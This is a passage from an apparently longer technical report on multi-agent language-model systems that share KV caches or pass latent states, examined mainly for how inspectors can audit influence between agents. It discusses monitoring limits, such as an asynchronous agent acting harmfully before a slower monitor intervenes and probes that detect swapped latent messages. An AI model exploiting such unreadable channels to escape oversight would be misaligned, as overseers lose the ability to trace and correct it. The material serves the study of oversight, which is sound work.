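where *N* is the number of agents and "Think" means that the model produces one token from everything in the brackets. An agent's 501st token can therefore depend on the first 500 tokens of every agent. At the end, the model writes a final answer from the prompt and all the agents' reasoning.

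A language model takes a single numbered sequence of tokens as input, but here several agents write at once. Group Think therefore reserves a range of positions for each agent. In an example with two agents, the prompt occupies positions 1 to 100. Agent 1 has a short heading at 101 to 110 and writes its reasoning in 111 to 160. Agent 2 has a heading at 161 to 170 and writes in 171 to 220.

Both slots gain one token at each step, so the KV cache fills positions in the order 111, 171, 112, 172 and so on. Normally a token can attend only to tokens at lower positions. In Group Think, the token at 112 can also attend to the one at 171, because 171 is already in the cache.

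The extra agents add little time on a personal computer, which spends most of each step moving the model's weights from memory to the processor. Once the weights are there, computing four tokens takes hardly longer than computing one.

### One cache in several orders

Rodionov and colleagues call their agents workers, and name the first two Alice and Bob. Each worker writes into its own block of the KV cache, and a common block holds the prompt and finished work. Each worker uses the common block first, the other worker's block second and its own block last, so it can continue from its own last word.

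In a long task, one worker's latest words could end up thousands of tokens away from the other's, and the workers would attend less to each other's text. So whenever a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the common block, under a heading with the worker's name and the paragraph's number. The result looks like a group chat, except that the workers also see each other's unfinished paragraphs.

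The same block now sits at different positions for different workers. Recomputing its entries for each worker at every step would be slow. Hogwild! avoids this by using a property of rotary position embeddings, the method by which most modern models keep track of position. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between them depends only on the distance. If ρ(x, i) is the vector *x* rotated for position *i*, then

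ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, j) = ρ(q, i − j) · k

The software can store every block as if it began at position 0 and rotate only the current queries. Suppose Bob's block begins at position 1,000 in Alice's order and at 1,300 in Bob's, and each worker is processing a token at position 1,500. To compare these tokens with Bob's block, the software rotates Alice's query as if it were at position 500 and Bob's as if it were at position 200. With *n* workers, this takes *n*(*n* + 1) rotations per step, or 20 for four workers, regardless of how long the blocks are.

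The workers also need to be told to cooperate. Their instructions say that they can see each other's thoughts as they write, and suggest dividing the work or checking each other's results. About every thousand tokens, the software also starts one worker's next paragraph with a question about whether its work is redundant. Without this question, a worker often continues its own reasoning without taking into account that another has already solved the problem.

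### What the agents gained

Hsu and colleagues tested Group Think by having agents list 100 different items (such as boys' names), compute the shortest routes between five points, and write short Python programs in several parts. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

The researchers measured time by the number of tokens each agent wrote, not in seconds. A group of *N* agents at first completed the lists almost *N* times as fast as one agent, but the advantage shrank as the lists filled up. Four agents halved the time needed to find the shortest routes. On the programs, a single agent stalled well short of a solution, while groups of four or more came close to solving them.

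More agents would help even if they ignored each other, so Hsu and colleagues also ran the same number of agents without letting them see each other's work. With few tokens per agent, the two groups did about equally well, because the connected agents spent some of their tokens coordinating. As the researchers added agents or tokens, the separate agents repeated each other more and the connected agents outperformed them.

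This comparison isolates the benefit of communication, but listing names is close to an ideal task for showing that benefit. Copies of one model are likely to start with the same common names, and duplicates don't count toward the score. In the published transcript, the connected agents avoided this overlap by dividing the names by origin, though nobody had told them to divide the list that way. One took classical names and another took Asian names.

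Rodionov and colleagues used harder problems, mainly with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. These are its percentages on 675 olympiad problems in mathematics and 236 in physics:

| Steps allowed | Maths, one worker | Maths, two workers | Physics, one worker | Physics, two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40.9 | 52.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| 4,096 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 26.0 | 33.2 |
| 8,192 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 31.4 | 38.1 |
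| 16,384 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 36.1 | 39.0 |

The second worker helped most when time was short. In maths, its advantage fell from 11 points to half a point as the number of steps grew.

Two workers also write two tokens per step, so in maths they saved time but not tokens. With 4,096 steps, they could write 8,192 tokens between them and solved 60.9 percent of the problems, while one worker writing 8,192 tokens solved 65.3 percent. In physics, the pair did slightly better than one worker for the same number of tokens, 33.2 against 31.4 percent, a difference of only about four problems.

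On one graphics card, a compressed version of the model took 417 seconds to write 8,192 tokens with one worker, 228 seconds with two and 121 seconds with four.

Rodionov and colleagues also had workers reason separately and then let the model read both attempts before answering. On a set of 817 maths problems, this beat a single worker but not two connected ones. A lone worker with the Hogwild! instructions did about as well as an ordinary one, so the prompt alone does not explain the gain. Six workers were faster than four at first but ended up somewhat less accurate, possibly because together they exceeded the length of text the model could handle. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, strayed from the task.

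### Later systems with a shared cache

Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) used the same rotation method in *Asynchronous Reasoning* to let a model think and answer at the same time. One stream contains the reasoning and another the reply to the user, and new input can arrive while both are running. The first visible words appeared within 5 seconds instead of minutes, and total delays fell by up to a factor of 12. Yandex Research's *The KV cache as an agent runtime* explains that the thinking stream can also pause the reply when the reasoning so far is insufficient. A user might still read a sentence based on a thought that the model soon abandons.

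In September 2026, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues turned this into a general programming tool called AsyncLLM (*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*). A developer defines several processes and lists which blocks of the cache each one can read. Access can be one-way. For example, a process that summarises the reasoning for a user can read the reasoning block, while the reasoning process cannot read the summary. An inspector who has the program can therefore rule out that the summary influenced the reasoning through the cache, which is impossible when every process can read every block.

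Yakushev and colleagues also used AsyncLLM, again without extra training, to follow live video, play the game Doom and watch computer logs for faults. AsyncLLM identified the fault in 19 of 34 log-monitoring tasks, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent that read the whole log first. But it needed fewer than half as many steps and answered, on average, after seeing 55 percent of the log. Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent working this way may take a harmful action before a slower monitoring process can intervene.

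The most recent design, *Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026), makes reading explicit again. It runs one model as a tree of branches over a shared cache and trains the model to manage them. To read another branch's work, a branch must request it with a tool call. The software then makes the other branch's cache entries available without copying any text. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48.3 percent of the questions on a difficult search benchmark, compared with 44.9 percent for a single agent trained with the same rewards.

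### What the inspector can read

In Group Think and Hogwild!, every token the agents write is readable text, and the software tracks which agent wrote it. The inspector can also read every agent's chain of thought, which many message-based systems discard. In Hogwild!, the software inserts the question about redundant work into the worker's own paragraph, so a transcript needs to mark these insertions to distinguish them from the worker's writing.

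The record does not mark any text as a message. When an agent writes "maybe the column is in feet", those words are both a step in its own reasoning and visible to every other agent. An agent that sends messages can reject a bad idea privately and send only its conclusion. In a live context, agents have no private drafts, so a guess that one withdraws after ten words may already have influenced another.

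Agents sometimes mention what they have noticed. In one Group Think transcript, Thinker 3 and Thinker 4 both set out to write a function that averages test scores. Thinker 3 then wrote that Thinker 4 had already started and that it would use Thinker 4's formula. It then wrote the whole function, including an identical comment, a few dozen tokens behind Thinker 4.

The remark is good evidence that Thinker 3 read what Thinker 4 was writing. The matching code is weaker evidence, because two copies of one model might well write the same few lines for such a simple job. The remark also didn't prevent the duplicate work that the agents were instructed to avoid.

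A transcript from Hogwild! shows how hard it is to judge whether agents have checked each other's work. Alice and Bob had to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bob calculated the total, 755,161, and found its square root, 869. Alice was testing small cases to find a general formula. Bob's 869 was already in the shared history when Alice tried *n*(*n* − 3) + 1, which gives 869 when *n* is 31, and noted that this matched Bob's calculation.

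Anyone can check that the formula is correct, but the transcript does not show whether Alice would have found it without an answer to aim for. If she had finished before seeing any of Bob's work, their agreement would count as two separate calculations. Because she had not, their agreement is weaker evidence, and an auditor who requires independent checks would have to reject it.

### Counting the possible influences

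A live context allows about as many direct influences between agents as turn-taking does. Suppose four agents write 1,000 tokens each, and each agent can see everything the others have already written. Either way, there are about 6 million pairs of tokens from different agents in which the later token could draw directly on the earlier one.

If the agents take turns, the first sees nothing from the others. Each of the second agent's 1,000 tokens can draw on 1,000 earlier ones, each of the third agent's on 2,000 and each of the fourth agent's on 3,000:

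1,000 × (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000) = 6,000,000

In a live context, an agent's token number *k* + 1 can draw on *k* tokens from each of the three others. Adding this up over four agents and 1,000 steps gives

4 × 3 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999) = 5,994,000

The totals are almost equal because, for any two tokens written by different agents, one nearly always comes first, and only the later one can depend on the earlier one. The missing 6,000 pairs are those in which two agents wrote their tokens in the same step. A version of Group Think that fills the slots one after another within each step would include those pairs, bringing its total to exactly 6,000,000.

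| | Taking turns | Live context |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of tokens with a possible direct influence | 6,000,000 | 5,994,000 |
| Links from one agent to another | 6 | 12 |
| Tokens written before seeing any other agent's work | 1,000 | 4 |
| Clear start and end to each contribution | Yes | No |

A live context mainly makes it harder for an inspector to tell which agent influenced which. When four agents take turns, each can influence only the agents after it. This gives six one-way links, and each opens only when the earlier agent has finished. If the fourth agent made a mistake, an inspector can rule out that it misled the first. In a live context, every agent can influence every other, which gives twelve links, and all of them stay open after the first step.

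Workers can then influence each other in both directions. In the cable job, A might write "300, but the column is in fe", and B might change its figure to 91. A sees this and writes "yes, 91 metres" without finishing the conversion. A's hint led to B's figure, which may then have persuaded A. If A had finished before B began, the inspector could at least be sure that B had not influenced A's conclusion.

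Exact timing helps with individual tokens, since a word at step 400 cannot have influenced one at step 300. Hogwild! could record this cheaply. For training or for restoring an interrupted run, Rodionov and colleagues propose saving how many tokens each block contained at each step and where the block stood relative to each worker. This takes

2 · t · n · (n + 1)

whole numbers for *n* workers and *t* steps. For four workers and 1,000 steps, that is 40,000 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes at four bytes each. An inspector could use them to reconstruct exactly what each worker could see when it wrote each token.

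Without that log, an inspector cannot recreate the cache from the saved text alone. Workers in Hogwild! can use each other's newest tokens before the model has finished processing them, so the internal states of two tokens can depend on each other. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* describes the resulting memory as "not equivalent to any sequential inference". Feeding the transcript back to the model in a sensible order would produce different states.

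### Why attention weights do not settle it

The model computes how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, so a single set of weights per layer comes to nearly 384 million weights for the 5,994,000 pairs, and each layer has several sets. Even a complete and well-organised list of these weights would not show an inspector the influence, for three reasons.

A large attention weight can have a small effect because the model multiplies each weight by the token's value before adding the results. Suppose B gives a weight of 0.7 to one of A's tokens and 0.1 to one of C's. If the values were single numbers, 0.1 for A's token and 4 for C's, A would contribute 0.07 and C 0.4. Real values are long vectors, and later layers may also leave part of the result unused.

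A's influence on B can also pass through B's own words. B may draw on A's half-sentence when it first writes "feet". When B writes "91" twenty tokens later, most of the weight may fall on its own "feet", so B would appear from the list to be relying on itself.

Finally, the weights describe only one run, so they can't show whether B would have written 91 without A's words. A log of messages can't show this either.

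There is even less to inspect in many newer models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. Recurrent layers add each token to a running summary of fixed size and keep no separate weight for each earlier token. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the *Octopus* study, has 48 recurrent layers and only 16 attention layers.

### Muting one worker

An inspector could instead remove one agent and run the others again. This is fairly simple when agents take turns. If four agents write in order and the inspector deletes the third agent's text, the first two texts stay the same and only the fourth agent has to write again.

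If the engineer mutes one agent in a live context from the start, all the others may write something different from their second token onward. Suppose each later token of the three remaining agents has a 1 percent chance of changing. The chance that all 300 of their tokens over the next 100 steps stay the same is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Once one token changes, the other agents see it and may respond to it, so the new run soon becomes a different conversation that the engineer can't compare with the old one line by line.

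Muting an agent halfway through does not help either, since its influence remains in what the others have already written. The engineer can still run the team many times with and without the agent, then compare how often each version orders 91 metres. That would measure the agent's effect on the result but would not identify which of its sentences mattered.

A narrower test would keep the saved words fixed. The engineer would process them again with the link from B to A closed, and look at the probability the model gives to each word that A actually wrote:

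ratio = p(word | everything A could see) / p(word | the same without B)

If "91" had a probability of 0.60 with B's words and 0.05 without them, B's words made it twelve times as likely. This ratio should jump where B's influence first enters A's text. It may then fall back toward 1 because A's own words now contain the idea, so an inspector who checked only the final answer could miss B's influence. With four agents, the engineer would need a separate pass for each of the twelve links between them.

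Closing a link is technically simple. The system in *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) answers many questions about one document at once, and keeps the answers apart by labelling each stream and blocking attention between streams with different labels. The change took about 80 lines in three existing files of a widely used program, plus a small extra package. A similar block could close one link and leave the others open.

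### Which tests exist

The tests of Group Think and Hogwild! compare whole groups. The researchers closed every link at once, changed the number of agents or removed parts of the instructions. The results show that seeing each other's work helps the agents, but the researchers did not mute one agent in a running group to measure its contribution. Nobody seems to have published the test with fixed words either, or planted an error in one agent and checked whether an inspector could trace it.

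One Hogwild! experiment is still useful to an inspector. Rodionov and colleagues let workers see each other's finished paragraphs but not unfinished ones. On the maths problems, this version did poorly with few steps but eventually caught up, so an operator with long tasks might lose little accuracy by using it. Each paragraph would then reach the other workers complete and at a recorded moment, much like a message to the whole group.

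GPT-4o graded how well the workers collaborated and gave higher scores when they could see every token. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the scores people gave to 100 of the transcripts.

Sha and colleagues come closest to testing one agent's influence on another. They took 366 points where one branch had read another's work and regenerated the reader's next reply, with that work delivered in different ways or not at all. Everything else before the reply stayed the same, so the branches had no time to diverge.

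When the reader did not have the other branch's work, 0.5 percent of its replies dealt with that branch's task instead of its own. The figure rose to 57.9 percent when the researchers pasted the work in as text, because the long passage displaced the reader's task in the recurrent layers. When only the attention layers could use the work, the figure fell to 2.7 percent, and the reader kept 92 percent of the answer information that the full text provided.

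This shows that how an agent receives another's work can matter as much as what the work contains, but it doesn't show which fact changed an answer. Removing the read operation from the trained model lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance. An inspector would be able to see from the log exactly when one branch read another, but a typical read covers about 18,300 tokens.

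## LatentMAS: agents that pass internal states instead of text

An inspector can read every word the agents write in a shared live context, but LatentMAS leaves much less text to read. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a team in which every agent except the last reasons without writing anything, then passes its KV cache to the next. They released the design in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

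### How an agent reasons without writing

A model normally ends each step by turning its last hidden state into a token. It compares the hidden state with an output table, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, to get the probabilities. Software picks a token and looks it up in a second table, the input table. The vector it finds there, called the token's embedding, is the model's next input. LatentMAS skips the token:

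1. The agent processes the question and the instructions for its role, which gives a hidden state *h* at the last layer.
2. Software multiplies *h* by an alignment matrix Wₐ and feeds the result back to the model as if it were the embedding of a new token.
3. The model processes this input, adds its keys and values to the cache and produces a new hidden state. Steps 2 and 3 repeat *m* times. Zou and colleagues tried values of *m* up to 80.
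4. Software copies the keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own cache.
5. The next agent does the same in its own role. Only the last agent picks tokens and writes an answer.

The cache that an agent hands over covers its instructions, its latent steps and everything it inherited from earlier agents.

The alignment matrix is there because hidden states from the end of a model differ statistically from the embeddings that its first layer normally receives. Leaving aside a scaling factor, Zou and colleagues choose the matrix that comes closest to converting each token's vector in the output table into the same token's vector in the input table:

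Wₐ = the W that minimises ‖W_out W − W_in‖²

They calculate it directly from the two tables, so the method needs no training.

How well this works depends on the model. Qwen3-4B uses one table for both purposes, so the matrix changes almost nothing. Qwen3-8B has two separate tables. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured a 92 percent error between the converted table and the real one, where a matrix of zeros would give 100 percent. Zou and colleagues report that the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percent on three tasks, but Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B recovered most of its lost accuracy when they removed it.

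### Accuracy, tokens and time

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3, but did not run every model on every benchmark. In the sequential teams, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in turn. In the hierarchical teams, a maths agent, a science agent and a code agent each worked on the question, and a summariser wrote the answer.

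The paper's abstract reports accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher, 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer output tokens and answers 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The token and speed figures compare LatentMAS with teams that exchange text, but the body of the paper gives 14.6 percent as the average accuracy gain of sequential LatentMAS teams over one model working alone. Compared with text teams, it reports average accuracy gains of 2.8 percent for sequential teams and 4.6 percent for hierarchical ones.

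Even these gains look high. The paper's tables contain 30 comparisons with text for each kind of team. They average out at 1.4 percentage points for sequential teams and 0.9 for hierarchical ones, or about 2.1 and 1.5 percent in relative terms. In 15 of the 60 comparisons the latent team did no better than the text team, and in nine of those it did worse. These examples show the range:

| Benchmark and model | Team | Text, % correct | LatentMAS, % correct | Speed-up over text |
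|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming), Qwen3-14B | Sequential | 81.1 | 86.5 | 3.2 times |
| MBPP+ (programming), Qwen3-8B | Sequential | 69.5 | 74.6 | 2.8 times |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths), Qwen3-8B | Sequential | 53.3 | 53.3 | 3.8 times |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), Qwen3-4B | Hierarchical | 92.5 | 91.7 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths), Qwen3-4B | Sequential | 89.8 | 88.2 | 5.3 times |

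The time savings are much more convincing, because LatentMAS was faster than the text team in every comparison, though usually slower than a single model. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, Qwen3-4B took 97 seconds alone, 260 seconds in a sequential latent team and 1,579 seconds in a text team.

The token counts leave out the latent steps. In the tables for hierarchical teams, a latent team's total is the same as its last agent's total. Three agents taking 80 steps each would add 240 steps, which is small compared with the thousands of tokens in a competition maths answer but large compared with the 308 tokens that one team needed for an easy science question.

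Other researchers who reran LatentMAS got less favourable results. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with teams that communicate in text, using 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Text was more accurate in 18, LatentMAS in one, and the other two were ties. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B got 77 percent right with text and 47 percent with LatentMAS. Yang and colleagues averaged results over seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, text averaged 80.6 percent and LatentMAS 72.9 percent. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 83.0 and 64.2 percent, and the LatentMAS teams often produced code that would not run.

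The gain over a single model also depends on how well the single model does. In Zou and colleagues' tests on medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B scored 47.7 percent alone and 66.3 percent in a latent team, one of the largest gains in the paper. When Yang and colleagues reran the comparison, the latent team scored 66.7 percent, but the single model scored 68.0. Different settings, such as the limit on answer length, may explain the discrepancy. Zou and colleagues also tuned their settings, while Yang and colleagues used 20 latent steps throughout. Still, a gain that depends this much on the baseline is weak evidence that passing internal states makes agents more accurate.

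The next section covers whether the last agent uses anything in the cache, a separate question that *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) and other controlled tests address.

### Where the figure of 235.7 comes from

Zou and colleagues also say that latent reasoning can be 235.7 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-4B. This figure comes from a theorem about how many different messages each channel could carry.

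An assumption in the paper's appendix makes the hidden states countable. If a hidden state is a list of *d* numbers, the appendix treats it as a sum of *d* independent directions of meaning. Each direction can be present, absent or reversed, with a coefficient of 1, 0 or −1. This gives 3ᵈ possible hidden states, and 3ᵈᵐ possible sequences of *m* latent steps. A text of *k* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* can take Vᵏ forms. For text to have at least as many forms as the latent steps,

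Vᵏ ≥ 3ᵈᵐ, so k / m ≥ d / log₃ V

Qwen3-4B has hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 151,900 tokens:

2,560 / log₃ 151,900 ≈ 2,560 / 10.86 ≈ 235.7

The larger models have longer hidden states, so the same formula gives 377.1 for Qwen3-8B and 471.4 for Qwen3-14B.

The result depends on the assumption of three levels. With no change in the model's behaviour, the ratio for Qwen3-4B would be 149 if each direction could only be present or absent, and 494 if each had ten levels.

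A channel's capacity also doesn't determine how much useful information passes through it. In the cable job, A needs to tell B that the supplier's lengths are in feet. That takes a handful of tokens, and a channel with 3²⁵⁶⁰ possible states would still carry only that one fact. Most of the sequences in the theorem would never occur. Latent steps involve no random choice, so the same model with the same instructions and question always produces the same sequence, apart from rounding. Nobody trained these models to encode a separate meaning in every direction, either.

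The measured savings are far smaller than the factor of 377 that the theorem gives. On the 2024 AIME problems with Qwen3-8B, the sequential text team wrote 38,596 tokens on average and the latent team wrote 8,953, a factor of 4.3. A single model wrote 12,891 tokens, so the solver in the latent team was evidently still doing most of its reasoning in text.

The paper also claims that passing the cache is "lossless". The proof shows that an agent reading stored keys and values gets the same result as it would by processing the same inputs again. This rules out copying errors, but it doesn't show that the next agent can make sense of what it receives. The paper further claims that latent teams need much less computation than text teams "to achieve the same expressiveness". That comparison assumes the first theorem, so it counts hundreds of tokens for the text team for each latent step.

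The theorems also leave out the cost of moving the cache. Liu gives a condition for when passing internal states saves time:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

*S* is the amount of data and *B* is the speed of the connection. The other terms are the time saved by not writing and reading text, and the time spent setting up the transfer, converting the states and inserting them. On easy science questions, Zhang and colleagues measured about 101 million numbers per question for LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B. At two bytes each, that is about 200 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. LatentMAS took 4.1 seconds per question and the text team took 18.7. If the agents ran on different computers with a 100-megabit connection, the transfer would take about 16 seconds, which would cancel the 14.6 seconds saved. Within one computer, the transfer would take very little time.

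### Other designs for passing internal states

Liu sorts 18 designs by whether the sender passes embeddings, hidden states or caches. Zhang and colleagues describe several of the same designs and add their own, KITE, which passes the cache from a single layer. In *J-Comm*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine embeddings with a list of scored tokens.

| What passes | Design | What the sender hands over | Learned parts |
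|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | CIPHER | An average of token embeddings, weighted by how likely the sender thought each token was | None |
| Embeddings and token scores | J-Comm | Weighted averages of embeddings, plus scores for 32 tokens at each step | None, but needs calibration |
| Hidden states | AC | The hidden state of the sender's last token | None |
| Hidden states | Interlat | A sequence of hidden states from the last layer | An interface between the agents |
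| Hidden states | ThoughtComm | "Latent thoughts" that a separate network extracts from hidden states | The separate network |
| Caches | Cache-to-Cache | The sender's cache for its context, converted for the receiver | A network that converts and merges caches |
| Caches | LatentMAS | The cache from every layer, including the latent steps | None |
| Caches | KITE | The cache from one layer, including the latent steps | None, but needs calibration |

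Caches are usually the largest of the three and the most closely tied to one model. Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, but different models generally need a learned conversion. Like the probes for collusion, all these designs need access to a model's internals.

J-Comm avoids conversion by using the vocabulary as a common reference. The sender passes the ID numbers of tokens with a score for each, and the receiver looks up the same tokens in its own tables. This makes J-Comm easier to inspect than the cache designs, because software could print the tokens as words. But the main version passes up to 400 steps with 32 scored tokens each, so one message could contain 12,800 scored tokens and no sentences. With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B, J-Comm beat text messages by 1.3 to 8.6 percentage points on the six question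 and programming benchmarks, and by 1.5 points on simulated household tasks.

### Smaller caches that work as well

Two studies from 2026 found that discarding most of the cache often doesn't hurt latent teams' performance, which suggests that capacity isn't what limits them.

Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, compressed the part of each agent's cache that comes from its prompt. They totaled the attention each prompt position received from the agent's latent steps and kept only the positions with the highest totals. They took the part of the discarded values that the kept values could not express, condensed it into a single correction, and added that correction to every kept value. They passed on the latent steps unchanged.

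This kept 9.9 to 20.2 percent of the prompt's cache, or about 100 positions per question, and cut the data passed between agents by a factor of 4.7. With Qwen3-4B, the best-performing version of the method on average came within a fraction of a point of the full cache:

| | Full cache, % correct | Compressed cache, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 58.2 | 59.7 |
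| MedQA (medical exams) | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.3 | 34.0 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 65.4 | 65.2 |

Performance fell most on graduate science questions, perhaps because they depend on details in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the prompt works more like a scratchpad in programming, and that removing redundant parts may help.

KITE goes further and drops all but one layer. To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues ran the solver with the full cache on 350 calibration questions and recorded its hidden states. They then gave it the cache from one layer at a time, made it process the same tokens, and measured how far its hidden states moved:

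D_l = average over tokens of ‖h_full − h_l‖² / d

The agents then passed only the layer with the smallest distance. This reduced the data by a factor of 28 to 36, depending on the model, and KITE was more accurate than full LatentMAS in all 21 combinations. On a programming benchmark, the solver gave its most likely next token a probability of around 90 percent when it received one layer, but this fell below 50 percent as the answer went on when it received the full cache. Much of the full cache may therefore have been confusing the solver.

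Compression lowers storage costs, which also helps an inspector because a firm is more likely to keep 6 megabytes per question than 200. But the correction that Li and colleagues add to each kept position comes from hundreds of discarded positions, so an inspector can no longer match a stored value to one part of the prompt.

### What is missing from the transcript

In a sequential team, only the solver produces text. The transcript would contain the instructions, the question and the solver's text, but no plan, criticism or revision.

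In LatentMAS, the critic's prompt describes the plan as being in "latent KV representation format" and instructs the critic to copy out the original plan and then give feedback on it. A critic that communicated in text would leave a written record of both, but the LatentMAS critic takes its latent steps and passes on its cache without producing any text.

The solver may still refer to work that nobody can read. In one of the paper's examples, the team calculates how many bees return to a hive. The solver writes that "according to the refiner's plan" it needs to track how many bees leave and return in each six-hour period, and correctly answers 75. An inspector can check the arithmetic but not whether the refiner had such a plan. The solver's instructions mention only "latent information for reference", but the cache it inherits also covers the refiner's instructions, which ask for a refined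 plan. The solver could have learned the refiner's role from those instructions and made up a plausible plan.

For the cable job, the transcript might end with a solver writing "the refined plan uses 91 metres". If the order were wrong, the inspector could not tell whether the planner misread the sheet, the critic missed the mistake, or the solver introduced it. The methods for finding the decisive step in a log could be applied only to the solver's words.

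An engineer who has the prompts and the exact version of the model should be able to recompute discarded states, with small rounding differences, because the latent steps involve no random choices. A firm could therefore avoid storing gigabytes of caches, but it would still have to interpret the states.

Zou and colleagues also tested a version that would leave a fuller record, in which each agent reasoned in text but passed its cache instead of a message. With Qwen3-8B, this version was 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points less accurate than full LatentMAS on three benchmarks, and slightly less accurate than an ordinary text team. On these figures, a firm that wants readable reasoning would do better to use text throughout, unless the time saved by not reprocessing the text matters more.

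### Turning the states back into words

Zou and colleagues don't mention the loss of readable messages in their impact statement, and they expect no immediate harm beyond what is usual for language models. But elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge a need to "audit and interpret" the latent process, and they offer a "debug mode" for that purpose.

In debug mode, each agent takes its latent steps as usual and also writes a text answer from the same instructions and inherited cache. The latent states go to the next agent, while the text is only for people to read. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand, using Qwen3-14B on school maths problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the latent states.

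That conclusion doesn't follow, because debug mode shows what the same model writes in the same situation and never decodes the states that pass to the next agent. A model tends to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong whether or not it writes, so the text and the final answer would often agree even if the latent steps contained nothing useful. A better test would swap in the latent states from another question and check whether the text still predicted the answer.

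One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. In the question, a single sentence gives the price of a doll as that of three action figures and the price of a red car as $4. The solver took this to mean that the doll costs as much as three figures plus a car, and got the total wrong. Zou and colleagues trace the error to the refiner, whose debug text contains the same mistake. But the critic's text had already made the doll's price depend on the red car, and the solver, which also had the question, could have misread it independently. According to the critic's text, the plan left out the doll's cost, but the planner's text includes it. At least in this case, the planner's text doesn't seem to match what the critic received.

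Other researchers have tried to read latent states directly, and the general subject seems easiest to recover. In *HyLaT* (2026), which mixes text with latent messages, the latent parts grouped by type of question although nobody had given the model those labels. Yang and colleagues trained probes to identify the subject from LatentMAS states. The first latent state was nearly as informative as text, but the gap between latent states and text widened in later steps, and the probes lost narrower topics faster than broad ones. An inspector might therefore learn that a message was about medicine without learning what it recommended.

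*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps "with high fidelity" from a single model's latent steps. Models of that kind are trained to reason this way, which may make their states more orderly than those in LatentMAS, whose models have no such training.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more precise figures in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a small reader to predict a model's eventual answer, out of four options, from its latent states. They used two small models, one based on GPT-2 and the other on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both of which had learned to reason in six latent steps.

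| Method | Answer identified, GPT-2 model | Answer identified, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |
| Reader without the latent states | 36% | 39% |
| Simple probe | 53% | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues' reader | 76% | 72% |
| Larger language model trained to describe the states | 77% | – |

When the model was fed the states back and asked to interpret them, with no extra training, it scored 24.5 percent, no better than guessing. The gain from 36 to 76 percent shows that the states contain a good deal of information about the coming answer, but the reader was still wrong about a quarter of the time with only four options to choose from.

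The same approach works on caches. In an artificial relay between two Qwen3-4B agents, Wang and colleagues compared the facts they could read from a cache with the sender's public statements. This caught 93.1 percent of swapped messages at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

These readers detect only what someone has trained them to detect. An inspector who suspects a unit error could train one to detect whether a cache contains 300 metres or 91, given enough examples of both. That reader would not reveal that the planner had also ordered the wrong type of cable. With a written plan, the inspector might have noticed the cable error while looking for something else.

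## Does the hidden message matter? A controlled test of LatentMAS

A reader like the one Wang and colleagues trained can show that a cache contains information about an answer, but the agent that receives the cache may not use that information. The extra instructions and computation that come with a team could also raise its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the agent used the information in the cache.

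In July 2026, Zhang and Emu tested whether the hidden message in LatentMAS matters in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* They kept the final agent the same and changed only the message it received. This is the replacement test from the cable example, applied to a message nobody can read.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

Researchers had already encountered this problem with much simpler agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games whose rewards depended on both players' choices. Before choosing, each player could send the other a symbol.

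The symbols came to predict the sender's next action, but in 89 to 99.9 percent of games, depending on the size of the game, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other player's choice. The symbols each player sent were just as predictive when the researchers replaced every one with a random symbol before it arrived, so that the players could not have learned anything from them. The correlation arose because each network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol. It mostly disappeared when the researchers used separate networks for the two.

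Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure listening by comparing what an agent does after the actual message with what it would do on average over the other possible messages:

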